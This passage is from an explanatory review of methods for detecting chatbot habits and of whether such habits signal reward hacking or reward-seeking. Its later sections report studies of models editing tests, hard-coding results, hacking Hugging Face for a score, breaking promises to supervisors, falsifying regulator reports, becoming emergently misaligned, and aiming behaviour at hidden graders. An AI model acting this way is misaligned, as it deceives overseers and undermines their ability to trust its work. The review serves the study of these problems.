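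Dunlap and colleagues compared mathematical solutions by Llama-405b and GPT-4o, using only problems that both had solved correctly, so checking the final answers would have shown no difference. Llama tended to put its steps under headings and to over-explain them, as in a solution that spelled out the order of operations for 2(6) + 4(3). The top five traits were enough to tell which model wrote a solution 97% of the time. AI judges preferred GPT-4o's solutions in 76% of comparisons, and solutions that over-explained tended to lose.

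The method misses habits that its proposer, GPT-4o, doesn't identify. In a comparison of ChatGPT's answers with human ones, it found most of the differences that 200 human annotators had identified, but not ChatGPT's tendency to make up facts. It can also easily miss rare habits, because GPT-4o is normally given only 20 pairs in each of three rounds. Dunlap and colleagues also warn that repeated runs can produce different traits.

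In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) used a similar method to compare two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The method produced the hypothesis that the newer preview version used more tables, a change Google had not documented. They then counted the tables directly and found that the share of answers with a table had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

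In the same study, one model's training made it assume its user was a woman, and neither of the two methods tested found this. Few of the 1,000 prompts gave the assumption any chance to appear, and it rarely appeared even on those. Comparing outputs requires access only to both models' answers, but it can find a habit only if the prompts bring it out.

### Extracting features with sparse autoencoders

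Another approach replaces the proposer with a large, ready-made set of features from a sparse autoencoder. This network converts a language model's internal representation of a piece of text into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and learns to reconstruct the original representation from the few nonzero ones. Each entry in the list is a feature that tends to respond to one recognizable concept, which another language model can name after reading examples of text that activate it.

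Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used an autoencoder with 61,521 labelled features. They ran all the text through a single "reader" model, so they did not need access to the internals of the models that wrote it. They found, for example, that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions more often than nine other leading models. They also found that Tulu-3, an open model, wrote "I hope it is correct" when a mathematics prompt had a particular format, because of a pattern in its training data. The method cost between a half and an eighth as much as having a language model read all the answers.

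Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, applied the idea to preference data, where a habit may be visible before anybody trains a model on the data. They converted the two answers in each comparison into lists of numbers, subtracted one list from the other, and trained an autoencoder on the differences. They used 32 features for each dataset, and about four were active in a typical comparison. They then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, adjusting for length much as LMArena's style control does.

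| Source of the votes | Feature of an answer | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF, a set of assistant dialogues | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 |
| Community Alignment, a set of conversations about values | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |

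Many of the refusals that lost on LMArena were proper responses to toxic requests. Movva and colleagues reversed the votes in the 1,000 comparisons where the refusal feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no loss in its other abilities. Llama 4 Maverick fell five places in a ranking recalculated with reversed votes, so its willingness to answer unsafe requests, and not only its formatting, may have won it votes.

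Movva and colleagues' method needs the preference data, which companies seldom publish. Its features accounted for only 67% of a reward model's improvement over guessing, so a trained reward model learns preferences that these features miss. They also left out questions with objectively correct answers, because the representations were unlikely to capture correctness. The method would therefore miss a preference for confident but wrong mathematics.

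### False discoveries

A search through thousands of features will turn up some differences by chance. If a developer compared two sets of answers from the same model on all 61,521 of Jiang and colleagues' features, about 3,076 would show a significant difference at the usual 5% threshold.

The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Movva and colleagues use it to check whether the names of their 32 features match what the features respond to, so their threshold drops from 0.05 to about 0.0016. With 61,521 tests, the threshold would be less than one in a million, and many real but modest habits would fail to meet it.

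The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false discoveries among the results that pass. The developer sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

k-th smallest p-value ≤ k × 0.05 / number of tests.

The features with the k smallest p-values then pass. With 1,000 tests, if the 20th smallest p-value is 0.001, at least 20 features pass, and on average no more than about 5% of discoveries should be false. A Bonferroni correction would accept only features with p-values below 0.00005.

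Checking results on new data gives further protection. If the 3,076 false discoveries had to pass a second test at the same 5% threshold, about 154 would remain. VibeCheck tests its proposals on answers that the proposer has not seen, as do Kempf and colleagues, although neither relies on a correction for the number of proposals. Both also depend on AI judges, and a judge that makes the same mistake on old and new answers will confirm a false difference.

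*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) combines these safeguards. Its system looks for superficial patterns that a text classifier might use as shortcuts. A language model reads examples without their labels and writes each suspected pattern as a short program that returns true or false. The system tests whether the pattern is associated with a particular label, applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, and repeats the test on separate data. A program always gives the same result for the same text, so this step avoids the judges' inconsistency, but it can't detect patterns that are hard to program, such as tone.

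### Editing the answer to test the cause

A pattern may have no effect on the classifier even if it reliably goes with a label. UNMASK therefore has a language model edit the pattern out of an example while keeping the example's meaning, and measures how much the classifier's prediction changes. The program confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks that the meaning is the same. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label.

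Ravuru and Srivastava tried this on two classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Of the ten patterns that had passed the statistical tests, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. One pattern paired "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. It multiplied the odds of the associated label by about ten in the data, but neither classifier relied on it, so a developer who used only the statistics would have tried to correct a fault that the models didn't have.

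They also searched preference data used to train reward models. In the safety questions, apologetic refusals were strongly associated with one side of the comparisons, and in another group of questions, length and formatting were associated with rejected answers. But they did not run the editing test on a reward model, so these results don't show what any reward model has learned from the data.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) ran such tests on actual reward models. Earlier studies had mostly edited answers to add traits from a fixed list, which can leave out important ones. Fein and colleagues, for example, found that reward models also favour the styles of particular language models and are affected by the order of the answers. RewardExplainer trains a language model to read two answers, knowing which one scored higher, and suggest specific traits that might explain the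 difference. Another model then adds the suggested trait to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. If the reward model favours that trait, the lower score should rise and the higher score should fall.

For the reward model FsfairX, 48% of the suggestions from one version of RewardExplainer passed both checks, compared with 36% of GPT-4o's. If the edits moved the scores at random, a suggestion with no real effect could still pass both checks up to a quarter of the time, so one success is weak evidence and success on many pairs is more convincing. The edits can also change something else by accident, such as how smoothly an answer reads.

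The system examined 50 pairs of answers scored by another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, and identified six suspicious preferences, including preferences for padding, needlessly formal wording, repetition of the user's own details and precise-looking confidence figures. The researchers then added these traits to rejected answers and trained the reward model to keep rejecting them. The comparison below includes a version trained on the same amount of ordinary preference data.

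| Test of RM-Mistral-7B | Original | Ordinary data | Data with the added traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardHackBench (resistance to reward hacking) | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| JudgeBiasBench (resistance to bias) | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| JudgeBench (general ability to judge answers) | 63.5 | 61.6 | 62.2 |

Ordinary data accounted for most of the improvement on RewardHackBench, while the targeted data mattered more on JudgeBiasBench. Both are fixed tests of the reward model, and the work on length penalties showed that better scores on such tests can't establish that a chatbot trained with that model would behave better.

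This approach needs many scores from the reward model, so outsiders can't use it on a company's private one. It would also miss a habit the reward doesn't favour, such as one the starting model already had.

### Deciding which differences are defects

None of these methods can determine whether a difference is a fault. Gemini's extra tables may have made its answers easier to read. UNMASK found that certain words went with positive film reviews, but those words express the opinion that a classifier is supposed to detect. Answers about sustainability had a low win rate, but Movva and colleagues read the prompts and concluded that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the users had asked. The annotators' choices were reasonable and not a sign of hostility to the subject, but a reward model could still learn from them to mark down sustainability where it matters.

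How often a difference occurs is a poor guide to its importance. Kempf and colleagues also examined a model trained to give risky financial advice. The description of its advice as "unethical, dangerous, or harmful" applied to only 3.4% of test prompts, while Gemini's change in table use applied to 11.4%. A developer who investigated the most frequent differences first would look at table use before dangerous advice.

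People also disagree about what counts as a fault. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of the annotators in the Community Alignment dataset preferred paragraphs to lists, although most preferred lists. Reddit users rewarded jokes that annotators in other datasets disliked. A developer has to decide whose preferences to follow, or let users choose.

User complaints help because they come from people who were trying to get something done when a habit got in the way. They also cover far more conversations than a test can. A habit that appears in one answer in 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1,000, but a service that gives a million answers a day will produce it about 100 times. The search that found OpenAI's goblins began with such complaints.

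Users' complaints can be vague, like the comments of judges who could say only that one game character moved more naturally than another. Users also tend to complain about habits that are easy to see. They can count emoji, but may never notice that a confident answer left out a necessary caveat, and they can't tell from their own conversations that a chatbot treats another group of users differently. Developers can use a complaint to choose prompts and a baseline for an automated comparison, but they have to look for the less visible habits without waiting for users to report them.

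## Whether these habits are early signs of misaligned optimization

Once developers have found a habit, they need to know whether it is only a nuisance or a warning of something worse. People who call a tic a warning sign may be making any of three claims:

- The reward is flawed, because it favours something that nobody wanted.
- The model is likely to cheat more seriously later, for example by tampering with the tests that score its code.
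- The model pursues reward as a goal, so it behaves well only when it expects a grader to reward good behaviour.

OpenAI found a reward that favoured creature words, but we would need different evidence to know whether ChatGPT would rewrite a failing test, or how it would behave if its context suggested that nobody was grading it.

### When a habit exposes a bad reward

The goblin habit, for example, led developers to a real fault in a reward. A reward that slightly favoured false reassurance could spread that habit through a model in the same way, and users would probably take longer to notice it than a rare word like "goblin". One commenter on the episode called OpenAI's fix superficial and its training process poorly understood, and warned that a superintelligent system would not let anyone reverse such a mistake.

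But even when the reward ranks answers correctly, a habit can come from the starting model, the optimizer or chance. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) gives an extreme example of the role of chance. Zhong trained a small Qwen model 60 times, using the model's own rating of each answer as the reward. Every run used the same starting model and the same prompts in the same order. The runs differed only in their random seeds and in which of two questions the model answered to give its rating, but they produced very different characters, including a Party loyalist, a model that claimed human-like feelings and one that wrote hyphenated word salad.

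A rating with no criteria constrains behaviour far less than a normal reward does, so ordinary training runs should differ from one another less than runs trained on such a rating. Still, a strange style in a single run is weak evidence that the reward favoured it.

A tic shows that the reward is mistaken, and not just that it leaves the style unconstrained, only if the tic raises an answer's score. Developers can check this by deleting the tic and rescoring the answer, so the first of the three claims is the easiest to test.

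### From padding to tampering

Wang and colleagues make the fullest case that small habits lead to worse ones. They argue that as models become more capable and are trained harder, they move up through the levels of reward hacking, from padding to tampering with tests. In their account, rewarded shortcuts teach a model the general lesson that satisfying the evaluator is easier than doing the task, which it can then apply wherever it finds a weak evaluator.

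Their survey doesn't follow one model through these stages. Its examples of padding come mostly from models trained on people's preferences, while its examples of rewritten tests come from coding agents. Both habits may arise because each kind of training has rewards that a model can exploit, not because one habit leads to the other.

The evidence that bad habits spread is strongest for cheating. *School of Reward Hacks*, a 2025 study by Taylor and colleagues, fine-tuned models on examples of reward hacking in harmless tasks such as poetry and simple coding. The models then produced fantasies about establishing dictatorships and encouraged harmful actions, according to *Emergent misalignment as contextual role inference*. This is emergent misalignment, broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow and seemingly unrelated habit. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues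 at Anthropic reported that it can also follow from reward hacking in production reinforcement learning, the kind companies use to train the models they release.

How far reward hacking spreads depends on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. After fine-tuning on hacks, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models hacked other coding problems much more readily than Qwen 3 models did.

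Whether a habit spreads also seems to depend on what it implies about the model. Betley and colleagues, who discovered emergent misalignment in early 2025, trained a model to write insecure code without warning the user, and it became broadly misaligned. This did not happen when the user had asked for insecure code for teaching purposes. A related remedy, inoculation prompting, changes the training prompts so that cheating is closer to what the developers asked for. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) notes that this partly prevents the spread but can leave undesirable behaviour.

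*Emergent misalignment as contextual role inference* argues from such results that a model infers what sort of character would act as the examples do, and plays that character elsewhere. If so, most stylistic tics should spread less harm than cheating does, because a bulleted list or an em dash doesn't suggest a bad character the way betraying a user's trust does.

Tics are also too common to help developers much in predicting which models will cheat. As a hypothetical example, suppose 20% of models go on to cheat seriously, and that 95% of those had a noticeable tic beforehand, compared with 90% of the rest. Finding a tic then raises the probability of serious cheating only from 20% to about 21%.

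### Harmful answers after training on taste

Two small experiments tested whether style alone can cause emergent misalignment. Woodruff (2025), in *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, started from the observation that misaligned models tend to express unpopular tastes in art, music and atmosphere. Woodruff selected some of these tastes and had a Claude model generate more. In each resulting training example, a user asks an open question about taste and the assistant gives an unpopular answer.

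After fine-tuning on this data, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time on the questions Betley and colleagues used. Training on popular tastes, expressed in the same contexts and with the same force, had a notably smaller effect. Training on unpopular tastes caused misalignment even when the answers expressed them mildly and explained them at length. The results also held for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

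The popular-taste control is good evidence that the kind of taste mattered, not just having opinions. But Woodruff started with tastes that misaligned models had expressed, so 15.9% may not be typical of unpopular tastes in general. One reader asked whether the model had become harmful or had only learned to give unpopular answers, some of which a judge would mark as misaligned. The reader suggested testing the model on advice that is unpopular but sensible, such as not simply following your passion when choosing a career. Another replied that judges in these tests also look for objectively dangerous advice, which is harder to dismiss as unpopular opinion.

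*Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* (Bostock, 2025) used an even less harmful style. Claude wrote 200 short answers that were correct but mentioned excrement wherever possible. For example, when asked how a farmer might improve crop yields, the assistant recommended spreading manure. A second Claude found nothing harmful in the data.

Bostock fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano, a very small model, on these answers and then asked it Betley and colleagues' eight main questions 200 times each. Harmful answers were rare but more common than before fine-tuning. They included a wish to hack into government systems and a suggestion to mix household cleaning products.

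Owain Evans, who helped make the original discovery, pointed out that even harmless fine-tuning can produce misaligned answers to these questions 1% to 2% of the time. That would be 16 to 32 of Bostock's 1,600 answers. Bostock then trained a control model on ordinary answers to the same training questions, and it gave fewer harmful answers than the crude model.

The control was not quite fair, because the crude answers changed the model more. Training loss, which is higher when the model gives the target answers a lower probability, fell from about 6 to 1 for the crude answers and from about 3 to 1 for the ordinary ones. However, a larger change doesn't always do more harm. *Will Non-Dual Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* reworded the same answers in a mystical style, so that the farmer spreading manure became "consciousness fertilizing itself as earth". The loss started even higher, at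 about 7, but the model produced less misalignment, and the author concluded that training on these answers does not cause emergent misalignment.

The measured rates also depend on the judge's instructions. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* found that the rates changed substantially when, for example, the instructions discounted answers that drifted into fiction.

*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* offers a reason why the effects of training on narrow data spread. In its experiments, which used openly harmful data, a general tendency to give harmful answers was a more stable and efficient solution than a tendency limited to the training topic. Experts surveyed beforehand did not predict that the effects would spread so widely, so intuitions about which styles are harmless may also be unreliable.

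Woodruff and Bostock each trained models on particular styles, while Taylor's and MacDiarmid's teams studied cheating. Neither style experiment measured whether the models cheated on tasks, so they don't directly support the claim that a tic predicts reward hacking. Both also trained models to imitate examples, whereas many chatbot habits developed during training with a reward. Longer answers, lists and bold type are generally popular, which makes them more like Woodruff's control data than the data that caused harm.

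### Seeking reward without any visible habit

A model can earn reward in unintended ways without having any notion of reward. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, separates reward hacking, which is about what a model does, from reward-seeking, in which the model reasons about what will score well and acts on it. Either can occur without the other:

| | Does not consider what will score well | Considers what will score well |
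|---|---|---|
| Acts as intended | Solves a coding task in the ordinary way | Doesn't hard-code the expected test results, because a grader would probably notice |
| Exploits the reward | A boat in a racing game spins in circles to collect points | Hard-codes the results, because it expects a higher score |

Most of the habits in robots and games are either similar to the boat's behaviour or involve no exploitation at all. A robot that vibrates its legs has no concept of a grader, and a chatbot could learn to write long answers without having that concept.

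The sceptic's best example is a model that refrains from cheating because it expects to be caught. It behaves well under supervision and may have no strange habits, but Meinke expects it to misbehave once it predicts that the grader is absent or easy to fool. A competent reward-seeker has a reason to drop any tic that graders dislike, so a clean style is no evidence that a model is safe.

Meinke thinks current models are fairly consistent reward-seekers. He cites an incident in which models hacked into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, to get a high score. He argues that training had surely never rewarded that particular act, so the models must have learned something more general than a set of rewarded tricks. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* is more cautious. It describes the unintended things models do to score well as still somewhat incoherent, but increasingly like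 the product of a motive to do well in training and tests.

An odd feature of a model's output occasionally comes from reasoning about a grader. Højmark and colleagues show a version of OpenAI's o3 adding unrelated text-processing code to its program because a hidden grading file checked for it. A reviewer seeing only the program might take this for the usual clutter in AI-written code. The researchers picked this example for its clarity, but such behaviour was common in tests they designed to elicit it. Two versions of o3 reasoned explicitly about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took final actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%.

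### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that aims to please its grader and one that aims to do what its developers intend will behave identically as long as the grader and developers agree. Højmark and colleagues therefore taught models that the grader and another party had opposite preferences, and measured which preference the models followed.

Telling a model about these preferences in the prompt doesn't work well. When the researchers tried it with GPT-5.5, the model treated the conflict as a test and wrote code in the style that users were said to prefer. The researchers instead fine-tuned models on thousands of invented news articles, company memos, academic papers and other documents that described the preferences as facts. The documents never showed an AI model acting on the preferences, so the models could not copy the behaviour from them.

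Most of the preferences concerned neutral matters of coding style:

- building a list in one compact expression (a comprehension) or with an explicit loop
- putting text in single or double quotation marks
- catching errors and carrying on, or letting the program fail at once

For each choice, the team trained two copies of a model. In one, the documents said that the grader preferred comprehensions and users preferred loops. In the other, they said the reverse. If R₁ and R₂ are the shares of programs with comprehensions from the first and second copies, then

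gap = log(R₁/(1 − R₁)) − log(R₂/(1 − R₂)).

A positive gap means that the model sided with the grader. Both parties' preferences have to appear, because a model told only the grader's may reasonably assume that users want the same thing. The researchers had seen models infer this way in earlier trials. They also paired the grader with OpenAI's leadership and fictional European laws.

To check the method, they trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in nearly every comparison. The exception was the version trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader in three of the four tests. The original model already favoured the grader, and the training weakened that preference without fully reversing it.

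### Grader-following during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints (saved versions) from a capabilities-focused training run of o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the models followed the grader's supposed style more strongly as training went on, though the increase was uncertain in some tests. Results for conflicts between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less, so the later models had not just become more responsive to documents in general.

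The next experiment was about honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it could complete its task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader wants the task done, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants the task done |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
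| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The choice of documents changed the odds of a broken promise by a factor of about 2 in the early version and about 68 in the late one. Under the first set of documents, the late version broke its promise about as often as it had before the fine-tuning, so those documents did not make it dishonest. The second set made it much more honest, apparently because it now predicted that honesty would score well. The pattern was similar in a second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators.

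Reward hacking and reward-seeking also occurred together. Redwood Research had trained versions of two open models on coding tasks, and both learned to edit the tests. The table shows the difference between R₁ and R₂ in percentage points, averaged over the conflicts between the grader and the other three parties.

| Model | Before training on hackable tasks | After |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 | 86 |
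| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 15 |

The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had apparently learned something broader than one trick. This is the best evidence here of a link between cheating and pursuing reward. But because the models had learned to cheat rather than to write in an irritating style, the experiment can't show that a stylistic tic leads to cheating or pursuing reward.

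All the evidence of an increase during training comes from a single run of one model family, and mostly from short programming tasks. The fine-tuning may also have changed the models in unintended ways, but it used the same documents for every checkpoint, so a flaw in the documents would not easily explain the increase. The method also doesn't distinguish a model that wants reward for its own sake from one that pleases graders only as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification.

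*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The effect did not appear. Olmo may be less focused on its grader, but Højmark and colleagues warn that a negative result on a new model could reflect a poor setup. They had to revise their own documents and training extensively to get reliable results.

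### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

If the o3 result is general, there should be a reason why training makes reward-seeking more common. The basic pressure is simple to calculate. Let x be the share of a model's answers that have some trait, and suppose a small training step multiplies each answer's probability by exp(ηR), where R is its reward and η is the step size, and then rescales. The share changes by about

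η × x(1 − x) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it).

A harmless tic can become more common just because it accompanies something that earns reward, whereas reward-seeking can grow because it helps in many tasks at once.

Suppose a model trains for 1,000 steps, and each step on a task where a strategy helps adds 0.01 to the log-odds of the model using that strategy rather than ordinary behaviour. A shortcut that works on only one task starts with odds of 1 to 10. Reasoning about the grader works on every task but starts with odds of 1 to 1,000.

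| Training | Final odds of each shortcut | Final odds of reasoning about the grader |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps on one task | 2,203 to 1 | 22 to 1 |
| 100 steps on each of ten tasks | 0.27 to 1 | 22 to 1 |

On one task, the shortcut stays 100 times as common as reasoning about the grader. With ten tasks, reasoning about the grader overtakes every shortcut, because it works on all of them while each shortcut gets only a tenth of the practice. These numbers are invented, and a real model's habits also interact, but *Physics of RL* reaches the same conclusion with a toy model, in which reward-seeking can become dominant from a very low starting probability if training is varied enough.

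*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), from Apollo Research with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a more general theory called Trait Selection Decomposition. It separates the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can measure each one. The team tested it on several training setups and models. The theory predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

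This weakens the case for treating tics as a warning sign. Training on varied tasks is a natural remedy for a habit that is rewarded in only one kind of task, such as padding answers for a particular reward model. If the theory is right, the same remedy could make reward-seeking more common while the visible habits fade.

### Tests that would separate the claims

Three tests could show whether a particular tic is a warning or only a nuisance.

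| Test | Expected result if the tic is harmless | Result that would support a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Change the model's belief about what its grader wants | The tic stays the same | The tic changes to suit the grader |
| Follow the tic and cheating through several training runs | Runs with the tic cheat no more than others | Runs with an early tic cheat more later |
| Remove the tic | Cheating stays the same | Cheating falls |

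Højmark and colleagues have run the first test, but on coding styles they chose for the purpose rather than habits that had developed in training. To apply it to the goblins, a developer could teach one copy of the model that graders dislike creature metaphors and users enjoy them, and teach another copy the opposite. If both copies mentioned goblins equally often, the word would probably be an automatic habit. If the first copy stopped mentioning them and the second mentioned them more, the model would be adjusting its style to the grader, which would support the third claim. Finding no difference between the copies is less informative, because a model can pursue reward in other ways and still have some automatic habits.

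The o3 experiment covers part of the second test, since it tracked grader-following across four checkpoints. It did not record when a tic appeared or whether cheating came afterwards. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a sudden rise in grader-following could warn developers of reward hacking during training, but they have not yet validated this use. The test also needs runs in which the tic doesn't appear, because the order of events in one run would prove little. A model might pick up an overused word early simply because a word is easier to learn than a way to fool a test suite.

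The effect of removing a tic is harder to interpret because it depends on the method. Correcting the reward might also reduce cheating, if the same fault caused both behaviours. Training the model only to avoid the overused phrase, as *Antislop* does, leaves the original reward's other effects in place. Suppose a developer tries both methods on copies of the same model. If cheating falls only when the reward is corrected, the tic and the cheating probably have a common cause. If it also falls when only the phrase is removed, the tic itself may have made the model more likely to cheat.

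None of the experiments described here removed a stylistic tic and then measured cheating. Inoculation prompting comes closest, but it changes how a model interprets cheating and doesn't change the model's style. Anyone who runs that test should measure cheating directly and also look for new habits, since a length penalty can shorten answers while making a model less accurate.
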